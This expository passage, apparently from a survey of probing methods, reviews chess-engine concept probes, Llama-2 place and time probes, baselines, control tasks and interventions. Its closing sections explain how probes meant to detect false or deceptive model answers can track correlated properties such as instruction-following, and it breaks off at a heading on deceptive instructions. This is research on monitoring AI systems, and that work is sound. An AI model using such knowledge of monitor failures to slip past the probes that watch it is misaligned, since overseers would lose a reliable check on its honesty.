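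This problem does not arise when the concept is not a weighted sum of the input. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, probed a language model that receives each game only as a text list of moves. For each square, a linear probe predicted which of 13 states the square was in (empty, or one of the 12 kinds of piece). No weighted sum of the text gives the board position, so an accurate probe shows that the model has computed it.

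### When and where concepts appear

For Stockfish's total score, R² was very low early in training and began to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps on, it was above 0.75 after ten layers, and it levelled off at about 128,000 steps. The scores for many other concepts also stayed low until about 32,000 steps. After that, they rose steeply over the first layers and usually levelled off after about the tenth. A second training run gave similar results.

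AlphaZero's play changed in the same period. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared games between checkpoints before he saw the probe results. He judged the network's grasp of material to be crude at 16,000 steps and solid at 32,000. McGrath and colleagues report that the later version won all 100 games against the earlier one. AlphaZero also settled on standard opening moves between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

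For concepts that involve threats, the score rises over the first layers because each step of the network's computation combines a square only with its immediate neighbours. It therefore takes several layers to compute that a bishop attacks a piece at the other end of the board. The score for whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move kept rising through the whole network, so AlphaZero's network itself seems to look ahead to some extent before the search begins.

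The probes scored close to zero at every layer for a few concepts, and they did badly on pawn concepts more often than on others. The penalty may again be the cause, since there are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece, and a probe needs more weights to cover them.

McGrath and colleagues say that no particular R² marks the point at which a network represents a concept, and they put more trust in sharp jumps in R². A score can also be imperfect because the network weights the parts of a concept differently. Stockfish's threats score, for example, combines several threats, each with its own weight. A network could detect every threat but weight them differently, and the probe would then have a low R².

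DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's network, so other researchers cannot check these results directly. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the method on Leela Chess Zero, an open project that trains networks in the same way. They used a version with AlphaZero's architecture and tested 12 checkpoints on eight concepts plus random labels. They describe the similarity to the AlphaZero results as striking. They reported the validation score for the better of two values of λ, which makes the scores slightly too high, but this is unlikely to matter with only two values.

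### Concepts that fade in later layers

In well-trained versions of AlphaZero, the scores for threats, piece count difference and imbalance peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. Imbalance is Stockfish's adjustment for particular combinations of pieces, such as the bishop pair. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use the information and then discard it, or may store it in a nonlinear form.

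A linear probe cannot distinguish between information that is missing and information that is present but not linearly readable. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) showed this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder compressed a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and reconstructed it almost perfectly. As training went on, a ridge probe on the 32 numbers became worse at predicting whether White had a queen. The information was still there, because the reconstructed board showed the queen. A small neural network probe predicted the queen's presence much better.

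In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a similar decline in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed four of its 18 layers for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts. Like the AlphaZero study, they used a lasso penalty that included the intercept, but their logistic probes minimised cross-entropy. Accuracy fell from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15.

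The evidence does not establish Lomasov and colleagues' conclusion that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations, since a concept stored nonlinearly would give the same result. They also tried a neural network probe, but it had the lowest accuracy for all six concepts on standard chess, so its own decline in the later layers is weak evidence about whether the information was lost.

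Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in random places on the back row. For knight outposts, the accuracy of a logistic probe trained on standard chess fell from 79.6% to 67.9%. They take this as a sign that the transformer relies on memorised patterns. But the probe was also trained only on standard positions, so either the transformer or the probe could have caused the drop. Probes trained on Chess960 alone did no better for most concepts, but their training set had only 240 positions.

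### The largest errors

McGrath and colleagues looked at the 0.05% of test positions, about 15, in which a probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. The probe used layer 10 of the fully trained network. In 12 of these positions it rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

The paper attributes these errors to how the two engines search. Stockfish looks further ahead when the players are in the middle of exchanging pieces, so its evaluation function can ignore that a queen is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. In such cases the label describes the position poorly, and the probe's "error" is arguably the better assessment.

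This was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they examined, so they did not pick it for its neat result. The result still covers only a handful of extreme cases, and most errors may have more ordinary causes.

### Concepts that matter to play

A probe's good score does not show that AlphaZero uses the concept. McGrath and colleagues point out that the probe may be predicting something correlated with the concept, and that chess concepts are hard to vary one at a time. For example, if a queen cannot move without exposing its own king to check, changing whether the queen can capture something also changes whether the king is in check.

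They therefore also ran a regression in the other direction, predicting the network's expected result from the concepts:

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is a list of concept values and tanh is a sigmoid rescaled to run from −1 to 1. They minimised the absolute error because squared error gave piece values that were too low. When piece counts were the only concepts, the weights came close to the textbook piece values after 128,000 training steps. When six of Stockfish's concepts were used, material became important early, and king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps.

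Imbalance had a weight of almost zero, although probes could predict it from the early layers. It seems to have little direct effect on AlphaZero's assessment of who is winning, at least once the other five concepts are known. The network could still use it to choose moves.

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, compared the two evaluation functions of a later version of Stockfish, 14.1. One is the traditional hand-written formula and the other is a small neural network that plays better. They fitted ridge probes to the network's input and first hidden layer, using 100,000 positions. They measured each concept's importance by how much it adds to R² when used to predict the engine's evaluation, averaged over all combinations of the other concepts.

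Every concept was easier to predict from the hidden layer than from the input. The probe score for "winnable", which lowers the evaluation of endgames that are hard to win, more than quadrupled, and the concept had the second-highest importance for the network (0.187, after material at 0.412). The probe score for "space", which had an importance of 0.002, hardly improved. The importances need some caution, because they should add up to the R² of a regression on all the concepts. They add up to about 0.75, but the paper elsewhere puts that R² below 0.5.

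King safety had an importance of only 0.019 for the network, compared with 0.086 for the hand-written formula, and its probe scores were generally low. But the network evaluated attacks on the king better than the formula did in the positions that Pálsson and Björnsson inspected. It had apparently learned a different and better notion of king safety, so the low probe scores are due as much to the label as to the network.

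In their 2024 study, Pálsson and Björnsson measured importance more directly. They retrained Stockfish's network six times, each time leaving out all training positions with one concept. Each retrained network then played 9,000 games against the normal one. The table gives the loss in Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength. A loss of 31.6 points corresponds to scoring 45.5% against the normal network.

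| Concept left out of training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a rook pair | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a knight pair | 10.0 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept is deliberately pointless, and its Elo loss is within the margin of error. Probes on the normal network predicted the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although leaving out the bishop pair lowered Elo by twice as much as leaving out the knight pair. Across all six concepts, the correlation between probe accuracy and Elo loss was 0.69 for ridge probes, 0.68 for decision trees and 0.73 for small neural networks.

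With only six concepts, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.69 runs from about −0.3 to 0.96. Pálsson and Björnsson also predicted each concept's Elo loss from the other five. Predictions based on the ridge probe's accuracy were wrong by 9.6 points on average, compared with 10.2 for guessing the average loss of the other five, so the probe's accuracy helped very little.

The drop in a probe's accuracy between the normal and the handicapped network predicted Elo loss better. Its correlation with Elo loss was 0.83 for ridge probes and 0.92 for neural network probes, and the average prediction error fell to 5.7 and 3.7 points respectively. Pálsson and Björnsson recommend more complex probes partly on this basis, but six concepts are too few to show that one type of probe is better than another. The method also requires retraining the network for every concept, which is infeasible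 for most large models. Elo loss is also an imperfect measure, because leaving out positions with one concept can remove other useful information.

A concept can also matter to the game and still be almost undetectable with a sparse linear probe. Hammersborg and Strümke trained a network to play on a 4×5 board, and it drew almost all its games, the correct result with best play. Yet probes on its activations barely detected whether the player to move was in check, even though being in check rules out most moves.

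Another way to test whether a program uses a concept is to watch how it plays. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) did this in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* with a version of AlphaZero for the board game Hex. They built positions that the program would win if it understood a concept and played the expected moves, and lose otherwise. They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient to show understanding, since a program might find the right moves for another reason.

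A network can compute the right continuation and still play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of a Leela network favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Probes could still predict the later moves of the winning line from the activations, and interfering with the activations for those moves changed the probability of the correct first move. In 68% of these puzzles the network played a quiet move instead, often in place of a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations away from the late layers' bias towards safe play, the network found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously failed.

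## What a probe's score shows

McGrath and colleagues could not have concluded much from their AlphaZero probes without also probing the raw board and an untrained network. Every probe score needs a baseline like these, and the conclusion can depend heavily on which baseline researchers choose. For example, two later papers tested Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for place and time in Llama-2 against different baselines.

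### R², accuracy and AUROC

For a continuous concept, the usual score is R² on held-out data:

R² = 1 − Σₙ (cₙ − ĉₙ)² / Σₙ (cₙ − c̄)²

Both sums run over the test examples. ĉₙ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the mean of the test labels. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts c̄ scores 0. The score has no lower limit, because a probe can do much worse than guessing the mean.

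R² measures errors relative to the spread of the labels, so a probe with a higher R² can make larger errors. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for places around the world had an R² of 0.88, while their probe for places in New York City had only 0.22. The New York probe's errors are still far smaller in kilometres, because the city is only about 50 km across and the world probe is typically wrong by several hundred kilometres.

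For a binary concept, accuracy is the share of examples on the correct side of a cut-off, and AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three positives the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negatives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.5, four of the six examples are classified correctly, so the accuracy is 0.67. The positive scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a positive and a negative, so the AUROC is 0.89. Halving all the scores lowers the accuracy to 0.5 with the same cut-off but leaves the AUROC unchanged. AUROC is therefore better for judging what the activations contain, and accuracy for judging a probe that has to make decisions.

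None of these scores accounts for how easy the concept is to predict from the input. An R² of 0 corresponds to guessing the average latitude for every place. This is a very weak baseline when a name in the dataset can include the state, as "Iowa's Dallas County" does.

### Place and time in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model, kept the activation of its last token and fitted ridge probes, with λ chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation. Besides the locations of places, the probes predicted the years in which historical figures died, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of news headlines. For year of death, the probe on Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.79. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and they were higher for larger models. Putting a question about the location before the name made little difference,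 but putting ten random tokens before it lowered the score. MLP probes were hardly better than linear ones.

Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that Llama-2 has some basic ingredients of a world model, and not just a large collection of superficial statistics. But they describe how a probe could succeed without any map in the network. Suppose the activations have a separate direction for each country, which is active when a place is in that country. A latitude probe can then give the French direction a weight of 46, the Japanese one 36 and the Kenyan one 0. It would put every place at the centre of its country and get a very high R². The network would store only which country each place is in, and the probe would learn where the countries are from its labels.

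### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's random tags for ELMo, described earlier, are a control task, on which a probe can do well only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Selectivity was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the large MLP.

Selectivity and accuracy can rank layers differently. Linear probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, at 97.2% and 96.6%, but selectivity was 26.0 points on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word may be easier to read from the first layer. This would help a probe predict both random tags and real ones, since most words have a usual part of speech. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy is therefore not good evidence that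 it represents grammar better.

The method assumes that only the probe can learn the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because a probe that works by prompting the language model reached 74% on random tags. This probe was the least selective in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the study's other tests had found it the most selective. The activations contain each word's identity, so a high control score depends on them as well as on the probe. Selectivity is best understood as a correction for what a probe could achieve by recognising words.

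A control task also has to suit the dataset. Giving every place its own random latitude would be useless, because each name occurs only once and no probe could predict the random latitude of an unseen name. The AlphaZero study's random labels had the same weakness. A better control would draw one random latitude per country and give it to every place there. A probe that can separate countries would do well on this task. If it scored as well as it does on real latitudes, the country directions would be enough to explain Gurnee and Tegmark's result. A clearly lower score on the control would suggest that the activations place neighbouring countries close together.

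*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses controls of this kind. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning leads to the right answer when the researchers copy it into a run without the reasoning. States from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but breaks any other. The probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so their scores depended on more than position.

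### Conditional probing

Another approach is to fit a second probe to a simple baseline, such as word embeddings, and subtract its score. This can go wrong if the network has dropped something that the baseline contains. Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives the example of a sentence that uses "record" once as a noun and once as a verb. A probe on the word embeddings gets 75% of the parts of speech right, because it has to give both uses the same tag. If a representation marks only the words whose part of speech is not their usual one, a probe on it gets 25%. Subtraction then gives −50 points, although the representation contains exactly the information that the baseline lacks.

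Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the second probe both inputs. With B for the baseline and [B; z] for the baseline and the activations joined into one vector, the conditional score is

score([B; z]) − score([B; 0])

where 0 is a vector of zeros that keeps the input the same length. In the example, the joint probe gets every word right, so the conditional score is 100 − 75 = 25 points.

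For RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, the two methods gave different results on part of speech. With simple subtraction, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers. The conditional score stayed high, so the information that faded was already available from the word embeddings. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods showed the same trend across layers.

For a continuous concept, the conditional score is the increase in R² from adding the activations to the baseline. Both inputs need a suitable penalty, because the joint vector has more dimensions than either part.

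### Word vectors as a baseline for place and time

In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz applied such a baseline to Gurnee and Tegmark's data, representing each name by the average of its words' published 300-dimensional embeddings. No network processes the name, so a probe on these averages can use only associations between words. The probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The table shows results for two of the three embeddings, GloVe and Word2Vec, next to those for Llama-2-7B.

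| Input to the probe | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, input embeddings averaged over the name | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| True country or century only | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Llama-2's input embeddings do no better than the word vectors, so most of its advantage comes from how its layers process the name. Reducing layer 24 to 300 dimensions lowers R² by only 0.01 or 0.02, so the larger number of dimensions does not explain the advantage. Adding the word vectors to the activations raises R² by at most 0.01, so the conditional score is almost the same as the simple difference from GloVe, about 0.4 for latitude and 0.3 for year of death.

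Barenholtz finds that most of this gain comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, no correlation was above 0.12. Word associations should reveal both country and century, because places in one country share a language and institutions, and people from one century share events and vocabulary.

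This is weaker evidence against a map or a timeline than it sounds, because a network with an excellent map would show the same pattern. In this dataset, 99.6% of the variance in year of death lies between centuries, so any noticeable gain in R² has to come from predicting the century more accurately. Similarly, 96% of the variance in latitude lies between countries.

The standard probe also understates how much local geography the activations contain. Barenholtz subtracted everything that a linear fit could predict from a place's country, then fitted a new probe to what remained. The correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. Using this local information would have done little to reduce the original probe's squared error, because differences within countries contribute so little to it. Word vectors account for part of the information,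 but the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39 after their contribution was also removed.

Some of Llama-2's advantage comes from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz tested this with Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article a fixed vector, learned partly from the words around links to the article. For names with such a vector, Wikipedia2Vec scored 0.79 on both coordinates, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2. For year of death the two were nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.82. The comparison favours Wikipedia2Vec, because it is given the correct article and the place names come from Wikipedia.

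It also shows a limitation of R². Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open language model, scored 0.77 and 0.81 on the coordinates, almost the same as Wikipedia2Vec. But its median error was 1,192 km, less than half Wikipedia2Vec's 2,448 km. A few very large errors can lower R² enough to offset much better predictions for typical places.

Barenholtz concludes that accurate predictions for held-out names cannot distinguish a model of the world from word associations, but does not claim that language models lack such a model. Llama-2-7B was the largest network in the comparison, and bigger ones may do better. Averaging word vectors ignores word order, so the baseline probably understates how much word associations can predict. The study did not test whether the networks use the information that the probes recover.

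### Holding out whole countries and continents

With a random split, the probe is tested on new names from countries it has already seen, so Gurnee and Tegmark also tried leaving one country at a time out of the training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-7B, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.17. Leaving out a century hardly changed the error for historical figures, but leaving out a borough of New York raised the error for places there from 0.33 to 0.47, close to chance.

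Gurnee and Tegmark found that their probes tended to put a country left out of training in roughly the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates. They call this weak evidence that the network has learned a map, but add that broader regional features, shared by neighbouring countries, could have the same effect.

When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the training data, R² became negative for every representation tested, which means the probes predicted worse than guessing the mean would have. For time, Barenholtz left out each of five blocks of years in turn.

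| Input to the probe | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 | −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | −0.40 | −0.94 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia2Vec articles | −0.03 | −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.19 |

The two language models generalised slightly to missing periods, while the static vectors did not. This is some evidence that the language models' representation of time goes beyond fixed word associations, although an R² of 0.19 is low.

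The longitude scores are weaker evidence about maps, because a linear probe could fail this test even if the activations encoded a perfect globe. Suppose the activations contained the exact sine and cosine of every place's longitude, and we fit a linear probe to three points on the equator, at 0°, 90° and 180° east. The fit is 90 − 90 cos(longitude). For Quito, at 78° west, it predicts 71° east, an error of 149°. The probe fails because the test requires it to extrapolate longitude in a straight line, but longitude wraps around a globe. With the Americas left out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 152°. This is close to the error in the example, but GloVe's was 142°, so the similarity doesn't show that Llama-2 has a globe. Latitude is nearly a linear function of position on a globe, except close to the poles, so the negative latitude scores are better evidence against a single global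 map that a linear probe can read.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every score with two reference points. The floor is the best R² that one could get from some restricted information O, such as the spelling of a name. The ceiling is the best R² that one could get from the full input I:

floor = 1 − E[Var(c | O)] / Var(c)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(c | I)] / Var(c)

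Here Var(c | O) is the variance that remains in the concept value once O is known, and E is the average over inputs. The difference between ceiling and floor is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling matters because some concepts are impossible to predict perfectly from the input. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, which requires estimating a hidden variance. On a new set of simulated data, a probe's R² for a quantity that depends on this variance fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about the quantity. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The conditional score roughly halved, which would have wrongly suggested that the representation had got worse.

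For published probes on language models, Garg set the ceiling to 1 and estimated the floor by fitting several standard regression methods to the input text. For Gurnee and Tegmark's data, the methods' only input was how often each sequence of two to four characters occurs in a name.

| Dataset | Floor from spelling | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B | Share recovered, 7B | Share recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
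| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21% | 54% |

The result for world places passes this test. Spelling explains a surprising amount, partly because about a quarter of the names include a state or province, but the probe on Llama-2 accounts for most of the rest. The New York result does not pass, because the 70B model's score of 0.36 is within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, so borough names and street numbers could explain it. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that large enough models could form detailed maps of individual cities because the 70B model did relatively well on New York.

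The floor for world places is also slightly higher than 0.59, the best score from averaged word vectors. Barenholtz's baseline score may therefore not require word associations, since the letters of the names give an equally good score.

Garg's other examples cover three more claims about what language models represent:

- **The Othello board.** The floor uses who placed each disc but ignores all later flips, and it gets 80% of squares right. A linear probe for black, white or empty gets 74%, so it shows nothing beyond the placement of discs. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the floor is 81% and a linear probe gets 99%, which is 92% of the headroom.
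- **True and false statements.** For most of the datasets, a classifier that sees only the wording is close to chance. For comparisons of numbers it is right at least 97% of the time, so probes trained and tested on those show little. But probes trained on number comparisons were also right 97% of the time on Spanish–English translations, where the wording classifier got 49%.
- **User attributes.** Earlier work had read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier on the text of the conversations got 92% to 98%. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself had written these conversations by playing users with a given attribute, so the data can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user.

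Some probes did not transfer from one set of statements to another. A probe trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements had an accuracy of 7% for a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% for a 70-billion-parameter one. The wording classifier scored 0%, because the cues it had learned predicted the opposite label in the new statements.

The share recovered depends on what the floor includes. If the Othello floor uses only the move number and a square's position, it falls to 62%, and the linear probe for black, white or empty recovers 33% of the headroom instead of a negative share. Garg therefore recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the scores, and reporting several if there is no obvious choice. The estimates for language models are also rough, because a ceiling of 1 can make the share too low and a floor from simple classifiers can make it too high.

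Recovering a high share of the headroom shows that Llama-2 provides information that the probe couldn't have learned from the training names. It isn't evidence of a map, because a probe could also recover most of the headroom from a network that represented only which country each place is in.

### Why a good score does not show use

Even a probe that recovered all the headroom would show only that the activations contain the information. Later layers may not use it. Gurnee and Tegmark make this point about their own probes.

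In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe can predict a property that doesn't help the model with its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it was the same in every example. An MLP probe still predicted the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy for one of the models, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of model trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

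Most of the information came from the models' pretrained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead and trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy for this kind of model fell to 61%, where chance is 50%. A network can therefore carry information that its current task doesn't require, because the information was in the input or was useful in earlier training.

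A network can also give a wrong answer when its activations contain the right one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which a model had to pick the right value from about 50. When the model was wrong, a linear probe on its last layer found the right value 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cautions against reading too much into results like this. The model's own accuracy on these trials is zero because only trials it got wrong are included, and the probe's success does not explain why the model gave the wrong answer.

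Hewitt argues that whether a network uses the information a probe finds isn't always the right question. Developers often adapt networks to new tasks, and information that is easy to extract may become useful then, even if the original network ignores it. This is a good reason to measure what activations contain. Use also matters less if the probe only has to detect something, such as lies. But a claim that Llama-2 works out its answers from an internal map is about what the network uses, so testing it requires an experiment that changes the activations.

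### Interventions that test use

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. In Llama-2-7B, they found one whose activation follows the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that ended with "was written in 19" and fixed this neuron's activation at different values, which changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried. This shows that the neuron can affect the dates the model predicts, but it is less clear whether it normally does. When they set the activation to zero on Wikipedia text, only two of the ten predictions that worsened most were digits of a year, and many of the others were titles of songs and albums.

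In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) changed the activations for city names in two smaller language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They used the gradient of a location probe to move its prediction closer to the city's true position or further away. Prediction of the city's country improved when the probe's prediction moved closer and worsened when it moved away, so the later layers respond to something that the probe reads. But the edits that helped used the true coordinates, so they may have supplied information about the country that the model lacked. The experiment therefore does not show how the model finds the country without help.

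*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) steered a model along directions for spatial relations between objects, then asked where an object was. Steering towards "above" produced that answer in all 100 cases. The researchers added the direction at the last token, just before the answer, so it may only have made the word "above" more likely. A more convincing test would steer an object's position at an earlier point in the text and check several consequences, such as whether the model's output also places the other object below it.

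The opposite approach is to delete the concept and see what the network can no longer do. Projecting out the probe's weight vector is not enough, because a new probe can usually still read the concept. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example in which two coordinates both equal the concept value and the probe uses only the first. Projecting out the probe's direction deletes the first coordinate, but a new probe can read the concept from the second. Performance collapses if the network's later layers use the first coordinate and stays the same if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs the concept, because the second coordinate still contains it.

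Jiang deleted a probe's direction from small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. A new probe was as accurate as the old one in every case checked, but one network still lost nearly a third of its accuracy on the bracket task. Jiang then kept fitting probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe did better than chance. In two pretrained models, this removed 71% and 89% of the accuracy on the task, while deleting the same number of random directions removed under 3%. The networks therefore depended on the deleted directions, although deleting a single direction had sometimes suggested otherwise.

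If we instead project out the pattern, which is (1, 1) in Jiang's two-coordinate example, a linear probe can no longer detect the concept, though information stored nonlinearly may remain.

In Llama-2, one could remove the latitude and longitude patterns from the activations of each place name, then fit new probes to confirm that R² has fallen to zero. The deletion has to start in an early layer and continue through the later ones, because otherwise other tokens may already have copied the location. One would then ask the model which of two towns is further north, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting random directions with the same variance. Accuracy on unrelated questions, such as which town is older, should fall less. Both towns should be in the same country, because deleting coordinates also deletes much of the information about countries, and the model could answer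 many questions about towns in different countries from the countries alone.

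## Whether a probe tracks the intended concept on new data

A probe can predict the labels of held-out examples perfectly and still measure the wrong property. This happens when another property coincides with the concept throughout the labelled data, including the held-out examples. The best-studied cases are probes for false or deceptive answers from language models. In 2026, several groups tested such probes on data in which truth did not coincide with the properties that usually accompany it, and many of the probes tracked one of those properties instead of truth.

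### Two properties with the same labels

Suppose a network's activations have two coordinates. The first is t, which is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. The second is s·k, where k is 1 if the answer follows the instructions and −1 if it breaks them, and s is how strongly the network represents instruction-following. We want a probe for t, but in the training data every true answer follows the instructions and every false one breaks them, so k = t. A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ then outputs (w₁ + s·w₂)t, so any weights with w₁ + s·w₂ = 1 fit the training data perfectly.

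The shortest such weight vector is (1, s)/(1 + s²). A ridge penalty multiplies both weights by the same factor, so it changes the length of this vector but not its direction. In new inputs whose instructions ask for a false answer, k = −t.

| s | Weights | Output for a true answer | AUROC on the new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 | 0 |

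All three probes are perfect on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, but on the new inputs, the probe for s = 2 ranks every false answer above every true one. The penalty shifts weight towards the coordinate that varies more, and the lasso puts all the weight there.

The training data do not vary in one direction of activation space, as also happens with too few examples. But here, adding more examples with k = t would not help, because the fit requires examples in which the two properties differ.

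If there is no noise, OLS needs only a few training examples with k = −t. When these make up 5% of the training set and s = 2, OLS finds the right weights, (1, 0). The difference in means is proportional to (1, 1.8), so it still ranks the new inputs backwards. A penalty can't replace such examples, and a strong one can cancel their benefit. Ridge also ranks the new inputs backwards once λ/N exceeds about 0.29.

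A probe can rely on a second property even if that property doesn't coincide with the concept in every training example. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for maximum-margin probes, which weakly penalised logistic probes approach on separable data. A maximum-margin probe gives weight to a second property whenever that property separates the examples nearest the boundary, even if the concept's own coordinates classify everything correctly. Suppose the positive examples are at (1, 1) and (3, −1) and the negative ones at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone separates the classes, but the maximum-margin weights are (0.5, 0.5) because using both coordinates widens the gap between them. A new positive example at (1, −1) would then land on the boundary.

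### Image probes trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much of a probe's accuracy can come from correlated features. They fitted logistic probes to a late layer of ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, with 50 positive and 50 negative images each. For each object, they then collected 50 false positives, which were images without the object that the probe had classified as positive, and trained a second probe to distinguish them from ordinary negatives.

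The second probe was trained without any examples of horses, yet it could detect them fairly well. Across all objects, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the normal ones. The two probes' weight vectors for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms.

Some of the 0.62 is a result of the procedure, because the first probe chose the second probe's training images. The 74% is stronger evidence because it comes from new images. It shows that features other than the object are enough for most of the accuracy, but the normal probe may also use the object.

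Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also replaced the background of each test image with a random one. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1% for logistic probes and from 80.4% to 53.5% for the difference in means, where guessing gives 50%. For probes trained to mark where the object is, it fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%. The new backgrounds may also make objects harder for ResNet-50 itself to recognise, so the probes are probably not responsible for the whole drop. Training a probe on the altered images would have shown how much information about the concept was left.

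Training on more images improved the accuracy of the logistic probes but not of the difference in means. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest this is because averaging gives rare counterexamples too little influence, as in the example with 5% counterexamples. This is a drawback of the difference in means, despite its stability and advantages for steering.

### Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions

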